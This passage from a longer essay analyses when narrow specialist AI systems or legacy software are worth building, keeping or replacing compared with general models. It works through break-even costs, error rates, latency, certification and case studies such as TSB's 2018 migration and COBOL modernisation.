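If the specialist costs $50,000 to build and $0.0005 per call, and the general model costs $0.01 per call, the specialist saves $0.0095 per call and pays for itself after about 5.3 million calls. A large bank may process that many payments in a day, while a small clinic may never make that many calls. If maintaining the specialist takes $10,000 worth of engineers' time a year, it needs about a million calls a year to cover that.

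An owner who already has a narrow system doesn't have to pay F again, so the system can be worth keeping even when a new one would not be worth building, as with Salter's old factories.

Progress in AI changes both sides of the comparison. AI that writes code and prepares data makes specialists cheaper to build, which lowers F. Better and cheaper general models lower c_g. With the specialist still at $0.0005 per call, the number of calls needed is:

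| Cost of building the specialist | General model at $0.01 | General model at $0.001 | General model at $0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5.3 million | 100 million | Never pays |
| $500 | 53,000 | 1 million | Never pays |

If building costs fall a hundredfold while the general model's price falls tenfold, the break-even point drops from 5.3 million calls to 1 million, so more specialists are worth building. But once a call to the general model costs less than a call to the specialist, using the specialist loses money even if it was free to build. Cheaper chips lower the running costs of both, which complicates the comparison.

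### Prices in late 2026

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI lists a much cheaper general model called GPT-6 Luna. For a call that sends 4,500 tokens and gets 100 back, compared with a specialist at $0.0005:

| General model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the call | Break-even if F = $50,000 | Break-even if F = $500 |
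|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.04 | 1.3 million calls | 13,000 calls |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.01 | 5.3 million calls | 53,000 calls |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0005 | Never | Never |

The best general models are getting cheaper, but not very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model costs the same as Astra and 20% less than its predecessor. That cut raises the break-even point by about a quarter. Switching from Astra to Luna cuts the price by a factor of 80, so the specialist's main competitor is the cheapest general model that can do the job. A model that reasons before it answers costs more, because the supplier also charges for reasoning tokens. With 2,000 of them, the Luna call would cost $0.0015, and a $500 specialist would pay for itself after 500,000 calls.

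*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes small models that extract findings from written reports on head scans. GPT-4o, an older general model, labelled 2,000 reports for $4.88, and training a small model on those labels, a method called distillation, cost another $1.17. The small model then cost about $0.00016 per report, against $0.0024 for GPT-4o, so it pays for itself after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year for three years.

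That figure is very favourable to the specialist system. It leaves out staff time. If an engineer spent $4,000 worth of time on the project, the break-even point would rise to about 1.8 million reports. It also assumes that the hospital pays for a processor only while using it. The training cost implies a processor rate of about $0.71 an hour, or $17 a day. A hospital that paid this around the clock would need about 7,100 reports a day to save money.

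The comparison with GPT-4o is also out of date, because OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027 and recommends Luna as the replacement. If Luna uses the same number of tokens, it will cost about $0.0001 per report, less than the specialist. If it is also accurate enough, the hospital would have no financial reason to use the specialist.

Labels are often the largest part of F. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a small local model with a rented one and derives the rule that the local model pays off if its labels cost no more in total than using the rented model for every decision. Training on 4,000 labels took 17 seconds, but if doctors charged $1 per label, the labels would cost $4,000. A general model at the GPT-4o price above would produce them for less than $10. But a small model trained on a general model's labels tends to copy its mistakes, so a hospital still needs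 doctors to check a sample.

Sometimes a narrow system would save too little money to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) estimates that diagnosing 10,000 cases a year would cost $72 with a small medical model and $110 to $128 with two general ones. The saving, which the paper calls material, is at most $56 a year. If setting up the small model cost $5,000, a hospital would need at least 89 years to recover the money.

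### The cost of mistakes

These calculations assume that both systems make equally many mistakes. If a mistake costs k, and the general model and the specialist make them at rates e_g and e_s, the break-even point becomes

F / [(c_g − c_s) + k(e_g − e_s)]

Suppose each mistake costs $5. If the $50,000 specialist makes one fewer mistake per thousand calls than the general model, it saves another half a cent per call and pays for itself after 3.4 million calls instead of 5.3 million. If it makes one more mistake per thousand, it needs 11 million calls. If it makes two more, it never pays for itself, because the extra mistakes cost more than the cheaper calls save.

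A model's mistakes often matter much more than its price. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) reports that one small model answered 55.4% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, for $12 per million questions. A somewhat larger model answered 84.3% correctly for $80. The extra $68 prevents 289,000 wrong answers, so the larger model is the better buy for anyone who would pay a fortieth of a cent to avoid a wrong answer.

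A narrow model can have high average accuracy and still make the mistakes that matter most. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that checks transcripts. At 10,000 checks a day, it would save $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, or a little over one cent per check. One of its jobs was to decide whether each case passed or failed, and it got 90.6% of 53 test cases right. But it answered "pass" every time, so it missed all five failures. If GPT-4o would have caught them, the saving disappears once each missed failure costs more than about 12 cents. The researchers expect more training examples of failures to fix the problem, as extra examples did on another part of the task.

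### When an answer has to be fast

Some jobs allow too little time for a general model. The payments company Stripe's fraud filter weighs more than 1,000 signals and decides in less than a tenth of a second, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. In Epoch AI's tests with reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to start answering a 50,000-token prompt, and GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.3 seconds. Epoch did not test very short prompts, but its fitted curves suggest that GPT-6 Astra would still take about 1.5 seconds to start answering them.

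Part of the delay comes from the network and queues at the supplier, and a bank could avoid that part by running a small general model on its own computers. Suppliers also sell faster service. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its "Ultrafast" mode, and will charge six times from March 2027. For a buyer who needs speed, this higher price is the one to use in the formula. At triple the rate, the Astra call costs $0.12, and the $50,000 specialist pays for itself after about 420,000 calls.

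In Complex Systems' *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, Stripe's Emily Sands says that the company uses older methods such as gradient-boosted trees for predictions that must be fast and easy to interpret, and large language models for other work.

### Small models inside agents

An agent may call a language model dozens of times during one job, and many of those calls are simple. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) argue that small models should handle most of them. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. An agent's calls tend to be repetitive and need answers in one strict format, which a developer can fine-tune a small model to produce. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter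 model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

Belcak and colleagues also describe how to convert an existing agent:

1. Record the agent's calls to its large model and remove private data.
2. Group similar calls, such as those that extract dates or summarise a certain type of document.
3. Choose a small model for each group and fine-tune it on the recorded examples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 of them.
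4. Repeat as the agent's work changes.

The large model therefore produces training data for its own replacements during its normal work. For three open-source agents, the group estimated that small models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls. It based these estimates on reading how the agents work and did not build the replacements. The saving would also be smaller than the share of calls replaced. If small models took 60% of an agent's calls at a twentieth of the price, but those calls were short and made up only 30% of its spending, the bill would fall by 28.5%.

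Later results give the idea some support. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new AI chip, cites a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools and did this better than a general model with 402 billion. But adding more small models does not always help. In *Rethinking Scale* (2026), Xinlin Wang tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on their own, with tools, and in teams. A single model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams cost more and gained little.

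Belcak and colleagues admit that large suppliers may keep general models cheap. A supplier with millions of customers can keep its computers busy all day, whereas a specialist model may sit idle between requests. They consider this question unsettled. A reader, Alexei Novikov, also objected, in a letter that NVIDIA published, that some people now see a single reasoning model as an alternative to a carefully arranged agent. Belcak replied that small models can reason too. In favour of small models, Novikov wrote that many banks cannot send confidential data to an outside supplier. Such a bank has to run its own model, although that could still be a general model.

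Specialist models are also becoming harder to make in one respect. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler hoped that experts would build their own models, partly by using fine-tuning services. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing ones in January 2027. It still sells versions of its general models for law and the life sciences, but they cost the same as the ordinary ones. Customers who want a cheap specialist model will mostly have to adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

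### Trying the cheaper model first

Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. In one form, called a cascade, a small model tries first and a large one takes over if it fails. If the small model succeeds a fraction p of the time, the average cost is c_s + (1 − p)c_g. This is less than c_g when

p > c_s / c_g

Suppose a small model costs a fifth as much as a large one. Trying the small model first and calling the large one only when it fails saves money on average if the small model succeeds more than 20% of the time, provided that someone can tell when it has failed.

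Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, applied this to real software problems. Their small model had 30 billion parameters and their large one 355 billion:

| Difficulty | Solved by the small model | Solved by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% | 77% |
| Medium | 36% | 68% |
| Hard | 2% | 36% |

Trying the small model first reduced computing time by 16.4% and solved slightly more problems than using the large model alone. Sorting the problems perfectly by difficulty in advance would have reduced it by only 17.9%. But the average problem took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, because the large model had to start again whenever the small one failed.

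Zhou and colleagues calculated these results from separate runs of the two models and used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the small model had failed. A company fixing a new bug seldom has such complete tests, so it would either accept some bad repairs or send more work to the large model. Both models were also general. Routing is good evidence that small models will stay useful, but a small general model can fill that role as well as a narrow one.

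### Biomni, calculators and chess engines

A general system does not have to pay F to use a narrow system that already exists. Suppose an agent needs to multiply two 12-digit numbers. It could reason through the multiplication in 5,000 tokens, which would cost $0.05 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price, or it could send a short request to a calculator and read the answer, using perhaps 50 tokens each way, for $0.0006. Using the calculator is about 80 times cheaper and avoids arithmetic mistakes. An agent helping a chess student can call a chess engine in the same way.

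Biomni, which Drexler gave as an example of orchestration, does this on a much larger scale. To build it, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Biomni*, 2025) had an AI agent read the 100 newest papers in each of 25 areas of biology and list the tools and data that the research needed. Human experts checked the tools. The system gives a language model access to 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. When a scientist asks a question, the model selects the resources that seem relevant, writes a plan, then writes and runs code that calls them, changing the plan as results come in. A typical task took 6 to 24 steps and used up to four of the specialised tools and one to eight software packages.

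The tools made a big difference. On questions that required searching biological databases, Biomni scored 74.4%, almost the same as human experts, while a model that could write code but lacked Biomni's design scored 40.8%. On eight more realistic tasks, Biomni scored on average about five times as high as the same language model without tools, and 43% higher than the code-writing model. The language model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, now several generations old, and a newer one might need less help. The researchers also did not compare Biomni with the best specialised method for each task. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* similarly points out that Biomni's breadth does not show that it has depth in pathology.

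Good tools also do not protect an agent from bad data. When a researcher gave Biomni readings from wearable sensors, it reported that people's temperature rose after meals by an average of 2.19°C, and by 15.56°C in one case. Body temperature does not rise that much after a meal, so a loose sensor or a change in skin temperature is a more likely explanation. A careful scientist would have investigated before attributing the rise to eating.

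By Rezaee's standard, an agent that calls a tool has not replaced it, so the tools in Biomni have survived, as have the calculator and the chess engine. As products, though, they may have been absorbed. The student no longer chooses the chess engine or sees its name, and the agent's developer could switch to another without telling anyone. Orchestration therefore protects a kind of tool better than it protects any particular tool or the company that sells it.

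### Programs that agents write for themselves

Agents can also create narrow systems. Suppose a firm has 10,000 invoices with dates in different formats. Having GPT-6.2 Sol rewrite the dates at a cent per invoice would cost $100. Astra could instead write a 2,000-token program for about $0.08, and the program would convert all the dates almost for free. With F this low, the program pays for itself after about eight invoices, or about 500 if someone spends $5 worth of time checking it. As general models get better at programming, they make narrow software worth writing for jobs that were once far too small.

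It is less clear whether agents create narrow programs faster than they retire old ones, and nobody seems to have counted. The answer also depends on how long each program lasts, since

programs in existence = programs created per day × average lifetime in days

An agent that writes 10,000 programs a day and deletes each after a minute has only about seven at any time. A bank that installs one program a month and keeps each for 15 years has 180. Agents could therefore write most of the world's new narrow programs while the number in long-term use falls.

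In its list of models due for retirement, OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5.3-Codex, a version specialised for programming, with a general model, GPT-6 Sol. But it recommends replacing older transcription models with newer transcription models. The company has evidently found specialisation more useful for transcription than for programming, at least in the products it sells.

### Fixed behaviour and certification

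Organisations that have tested a system carefully want it to stay the same. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised versions. When it retires a model, it also retires the versions fine-tuned from it. The original GPT-5, released in August 2025, will shut down in December 2026, after 16 months. If testing a model for a medical use cost $200,000, repeating the tests every 16 months would cost an average of $150,000 a year, compared with $20,000 a year for a system that was tested once and stayed unchanged for ten years.

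How easily a hospital can rely on past tests of a system depends partly on who controls it. A hospital can keep an open-weight general model unchanged for as long as it likes, while the supplier of a rented scan reader can update or withdraw it. But a general model's breadth also makes it harder to test. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of a single-task system has a clear purpose and can cover the intended range of inputs, and that other people can repeat it. A general model has no single purpose to test, and its score on a broad exam may be a poor guide to how it will do in a particular job. A hospital can regain much of the narrow system's advantage by testing a general model on one task and using it only for that task.

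Another advantage of the simplest narrow systems is that engineers can check everything they might do. A safety controller in a chemical plant might read ten on/off sensors and decide whether to open a valve. The sensors have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and a computer can test them all in about a second. A 100-token request to a language model, with each token chosen from 100,000 possibilities, has 10⁵⁰⁰ versions, so no one can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

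Testing by trial is particularly inadequate in aviation, where authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that r is below one in a billion, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. They can run many simulations at once, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulations are. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing how the software works, which is feasible for a conventional autopilot and much harder for a large neural network.

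Engineers can still use a general model where safety standards are strict if a simple, separate system enforces the limits. The model might adjust a chemical process to save energy, while a controller shuts the process down if the pressure gets too high. Only the controller then needs to meet the strictest standard. Narrow systems like this controller would keep their role even if general models became more capable, because they don't need to be better at the main job.

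### What it would take to replace a mammography system

A narrow neural network is also too complicated to check on every possible input, so doctors need evidence from patients. The best example is a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and a second radiologist usually read only the scans with the highest scores. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and AI support did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

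These percentages are the share of all cancers that screening found, counting "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed before the next screening, in the total. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. For every 738 cancers that screening found without AI, there were 262 interval cancers. A 12% reduction leaves about 231, so to reach 80.5%, screening with AI must have found about 950. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, which is a known problem with screening.

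A general model for this job would have to be tested against radiologists who already have AI support. Researchers could start cheaply by running it on stored scans from women whose later health they know. This would show whether it spots the same cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its advice. Testing that would take a large new trial. If each group in the Swedish trial had about 400 cancers, the margin of error on the difference between the groups was nearly 6 percentage points. Researchers would need about 800,000 women to establish that a general model was within 2 points of the existing software.

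The price of a call would hardly affect the decision. Suppose 8 women in every 1,000 have cancer and a missed cancer costs $100,000 in treatment and harm. A system that misses one more of every 100 cancers costs an extra $8 per woman screened, which is 200 times the price of the Astra call above.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to count the interval cancers, and GPT-5 will be retired after only 16 months. A general model retired on that schedule would be gone before a trial like that ended, and doctors would have to decide how far the results applied to its successor. A hospital that wanted direct evidence would need a supplier willing to keep one version running for many years, or an open-weight model it could keep itself.

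## Will AI finally replace legacy software, or keep it running?

Like hospitals, banks and government agencies find it harder to approve a new system than to keep one that works, and they depend on software that is decades old. Most of this software does a narrow task, such as calculating pay, keeping accounts or processing tax returns, and involves no machine learning. If AI makes these programs cheap to rewrite, their owners may finally replace them, but AI could also make them cheaper to keep.

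### How much old software is in use

Nobody knows how much old software the US government runs, but its auditors have looked closely at the worst cases. For *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on age, running costs, security and other factors, and picked out the 11 with the worst scores. These 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Six of them show how differently software and hardware age:

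| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year |
| Supports patient care and administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Processes taxes (a separate system) | 51 years | 6 months |
| Monitors radiation | 51 years | 16 years |
| Helps operate dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years |

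Both tax systems run on nearly new computers. Their owners have replaced the machines but kept the programs, which are partly written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959.

The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems in the 2025 financial year. That figure is a poor measure of old software because it includes systems installed last year, and agencies do not have to report which ones are old. A better count is available for the tax service, where GAO's January 2023 review found that about a third of applications were outdated, with ages ranging from 25 to 64 years.

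Figures for banks are much less reliable. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) gives the commonly quoted figures that COBOL handles an estimated 95% of US cash machine transactions and that hundreds of billions of lines of it are in use. Anthropic sells a tool for updating COBOL, so it benefits if the market looks large. The figures are also hard to interpret. A withdrawal may pass through several computers, and it might be counted even if only one of them runs a COBOL program. The line count may include copies and code that no longer does anything.

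Air traffic control has some of the best-known examples of old technology. In 2025, US controllers still relied on floppy disks, paper strips and computers running Windows 95 (MPR News, 2025). Staff at more than 400 sites use the disks to load information such as weather conditions onto controllers' displays, according to TechSpot's *It's almost 2027, and the FAA is finally replacing the floppy disks* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced the first replacements on 5 November 2026. It plans to equip 435 facilities by the end of 2028, according to Ryan's *FAA Begins Replacing Floppy Disks in ATC Upgrade* (2026).

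After an old system failed in 2023 and shut down the national airspace, the FAA reviewed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It judged 51 of them unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, according to GAO.

Old systems get replaced, but slowly. In 2019 agencies named the 65 systems that most needed modernising, and by February 2025 they had finished modernising 28. At that rate, half the systems on such a list would remain after about seven years. Most old software probably lasts longer, since these were the systems agencies most wanted to change.

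### What a replacement involves

Before a city can replace a 40-year-old payroll program, its engineers have to find out what the program does. The manual may describe the rules of 1986, but programmers have since added exceptions, perhaps for firefighters who changed pension schemes in 1997. If those programmers have retired, the code may be the only complete description of the rules. An engineer who finds an odd line can't tell whether it is a mistake or a legal requirement.

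The program also sends files to banks, the tax office and a pension fund. Their software may rely on details that nobody wrote down, such as a file arriving before 2 a.m. or a column that is always blank. The new program has to reproduce these details, or the city has to persuade these organizations to change their systems.

Rules that rarely apply are hard to test. Say the city issues 600,000 payslips a year, and the old program has 500 rules that each affect one payslip in 100,000. If the engineers overlooked all 500 and tested the new program on 20,000 random payslips, each missing rule would have an 82% chance of going undetected. About 410 rules would still be missing after the test, and the city would issue roughly 2,500 wrong payslips a year.

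A careful city would therefore run both programs side by side and compare every payslip, ideally for a full year to include the end of the tax year. It would pay for two systems during that time, and delays would add to the bill. The US Department of Education kept one old student aid system longer than planned, at an estimated cost of at least $26.5 million.

Even a finished replacement may not satisfy its users. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records, and abandoned the first three attempts. The fourth began in 2017 and reached its first hospital in 2020. In 2023, after installing the new system at five medical centres, the department paused the project because patients and staff said the system was not meeting their expectations. The department later resumed the project, but users at those five centres were still generally dissatisfied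 in 2025.

### TSB's move in 2018

The British bank TSB split from Lloyds in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own software. TSB expected this to save £160 million a year, according to Computer Weekly. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reports that the project involved more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people.

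TSB moved most of its customers to a new system over one weekend in April 2018, with no practical way to go back. The system had two data centres, so that one could keep running if the other failed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB had planned to test the two centres working together, but in the last few weeks before the move it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one. Staff made this decision informally and did not record it or refer it to senior managers. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together locked customers out of the app and website.

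Some of the bank's 5.2 million customers still had problems months later. According to the Bank of England, TSB did not return to normal until December. TSB (2019) put the cost of the failure at £330.2 million, of which it hoped to recover £153 million from its supplier. BBC's *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos* reports that about £125 million was spent on compensating customers and sorting out their problems, and that fraud and operational losses came to £49 million. In 2022 regulators fined the bank another £48.65 million.

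The £330.2 million equalled about two years of TSB's expected savings, so the move could still have been worth the risk. A bank with less to gain would have more reason to wait. If it expected to save £5 million a year and had a 10% chance of a failure this expensive, the risk would cost it £33 million on average, or more than six years of savings.

Managers may be even more cautious than this calculation suggests, because they can be personally liable. The Bank of England announced that the Prudential Regulation Authority had fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. An executive who keeps an old system for another year rarely faces such a penalty, even if the delay costs the organisation more in the long run.

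TSB's records moved across successfully, and the regulators blamed the failure on poor planning, testing and oversight of suppliers. A perfect AI translator would not have prevented it, though AI might have helped TSB finish its tests on time.

### AI that reads old code

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help companies modernise COBOL systems. Anthropic argued that such projects had stalled because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. The tool explores a large collection of programs, works out which parts depend on which, and documents what they do. Anthropic expected projects that once took years to take a few quarters, according to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*.

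This is a seller's estimate of what its product can do, and it holds only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work. If a project that used to take three years has to take nine months, then testing, running both systems side by side and getting approval must fit into those nine months, even if AI does the analysis and rewriting instantly. The city that wanted to compare its payslips for a full year could not meet that schedule.

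AI should be better at translating an old program than at designing a new one, because engineers can check the translation by giving both versions the same data and comparing the results. General models have improved fastest on work that a computer can check this way. Engineers could replay ten years of payroll records in a few days, which would catch many rare cases and might persuade the city to run both programs side by side for a shorter time.

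The method has two weaknesses. It treats the old program as correct, so a faithful translation will preserve a 30-year-old mistake unless somebody notices and fixes it. It also tests only the program itself. Replaying old bank transactions would not have revealed that TSB's two data centres failed when used together.

Small error rates also matter in a large system. Suppose AI makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 lines it translates. A system of 10 million lines would contain 1,000 mistakes, and tests that caught 95% of them would leave 50. Accuracy on short programs is therefore weak evidence that AI can translate a whole bank's software. The best evidence would be results from large translated systems that have gone live, including how many errors customers encountered and whether the owner could switch off the old system.

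If these projects succeed, AI will make COBOL obsolete, but mostly by replacing one narrow system with another. A city would still use payroll software, because it wants the same rules applied in the same way every month, and an ordinary program does this more cheaply and predictably than a general model that works out each payslip afresh.

### The fall in IBM's shares

Much of the world's COBOL runs on IBM's mainframes, large computers that process huge numbers of transactions, and investors reacted to Anthropic's announcement as if it threatened IBM. IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest daily fall since October 2000, according to Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026). Shares in the consulting firms Accenture and Cognizant also fell, according to Tech Newsday's *IBM stock drops as Anthropic targets COBOL consulting with new AI tool* (2026).

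The day's fall brought IBM's decline for February to 27%, according to Vlastelica (2026) in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*. The shares must therefore have lost about 16% before the COBOL announcement, so it cannot explain all of that month's losses. Investors were also selling shares in business software companies in early 2026 because they feared AI agents would replace those companies' products.

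A large fall in a share price can reflect a small change in expectations. In a simple model, a company is worth

value = annual profit / (r − g)

where r is the return investors require and g is how fast they expect profits to grow. If r is 8% and g is 4%, the company is worth 25 times its annual profit. If investors lower their forecast of growth from 4% to 3.4%, its value falls by 13%. The fall in IBM's shares is therefore compatible with investors expecting mainframes to last for decades.

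A company's revenue can also be a misleading sign of whether customers are leaving. A bank that decides to abandon its mainframe has to keep paying for it while it builds and tests a replacement, so the supplier's revenue could hold up for years. Conversely, if a company charges for each employee who uses its software, and a customer's AI agents do the work of 100 employees through one account, the company may lose most of its revenue from that customer even though the customer uses the software as much as ever.

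### Making old systems cheaper to keep

AI can make an old system cheaper to keep as well as cheaper to replace. Agencies say they want to replace COBOL programs partly because few people can still maintain them, and those who can are expensive. This reason becomes much weaker if an AI can explain and repair the code. The documentation that Claude Code produces is as useful for fixing an old program as for rewriting it.

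Imagine that an old system costs $10 million a year to run, its replacement would cost $4 million a year, and switching would cost $60 million:

| | Old system, per year | New system, per year | Cost of switching | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $10 million | $4 million | $60 million | 10 years |
| AI halves the cost of switching | $10 million | $4 million | $30 million | 5 years |
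| AI also makes the old system cheaper to run | $6 million | $4 million | $30 million | 15 years |

In the last case, AI has made switching cheaper but less worthwhile. If AI also cut the new system's running cost to $3 million, the owner would recover the money in 10 years, the same as without AI. Better AI could therefore speed up replacement, slow it down or make no difference.

AI agents that can operate a computer through its screen offer another way to keep old software. Suppose an insurer's staff copy details from emails into a program from 1990. An agent could do the copying, and customers could deal with the agent without seeing the old program. The insurer would get much of the benefit of a modern system without moving any data. But the agent would be one more thing that depends on the old program, which could make the program harder to remove later.

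Using an AI agent to operate old software leaves some of the software's problems in place. The US tax service's main system for individual taxpayers can't give an up-to-date view of an account, so an agent that reads it would get out-of-date information too. Seven of the 11 systems GAO picked out have known security weaknesses that agencies can't fix without modernising the systems, and four use some hardware or software that the manufacturer no longer supports. AI that finds flaws in old code would also help attackers, which makes keeping these systems riskier.

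Savings on maintenance can also pay for replacement. The FAA gets about $4 billion a year for modernisation, but its head told lawmakers that most of this goes on maintaining old systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*. If maintenance took $3 billion and AI cut that by a third, the FAA could double its spending on replacements from $1 billion to $2 billion. An agency whose budget was not fixed might keep the old systems and save the money.

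### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such limits as fixed, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

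The argument develops one in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet. The history of government software supports their argument, because agencies have failed to make decisions and plans that did not require better programmers. Nearly a decade ago, GAO recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify the old systems they needed to replace, but the office still had not done so by 2025. The tax service had chosen 107 old systems for retirement by December 2023, but had no specific plan for switching off 105 of them.

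People who expect faster change reply that organisations are slow because people do the planning, checking and persuading, and that AI will take over this work too. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear a reason to believe that anything a human can do, including managing other AIs, is beyond AI. If AI can't yet do a task, companies could pay people to be recorded doing it, then train the next model on the recordings.

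TSB's failure gives both sides some support. Before the move, the bank's board considered a 972-page memo on whether the new system was ready, a day after the final report on one set of tests arrived. That report mentioned that some of the tests had covered only one data centre, but the summary prepared for the decision did not state this explicitly. An AI could have read everything overnight and warned the board. But the staff who agreed to test only one data centre did not consider this a risk, so the board might not have listened. TSB had also announced a new target for the move before it finished replanning the project.

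Organisations can be slow to replace legacy software because there is a lot of work to do, or because someone has to accept responsibility for the result. AI can already help with the work by documenting code and writing tests, but responsibility is harder to hand over. If regulators will hold an executive liable for a failed migration, the executive may want months of evidence that the new system works, however quickly AI produces it. Governments could change those rules, and a long record of successful migrations by AI would give them a reason to, but that record would take years to build.

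TSB's experience suggests that competition puts only weak pressure on retail banks to replace old software faster. A new bank can start with modern software and take customers from banks that still use COBOL. But only about 80,000 customers switched away from TSB in 2018, after some had gone weeks without services. That was 30,000 more than the year before, an increase equal to about 0.6% of its customers. The tax service has no competitors, so it can keep a 60-year-old program for as long as Congress will pay for it.
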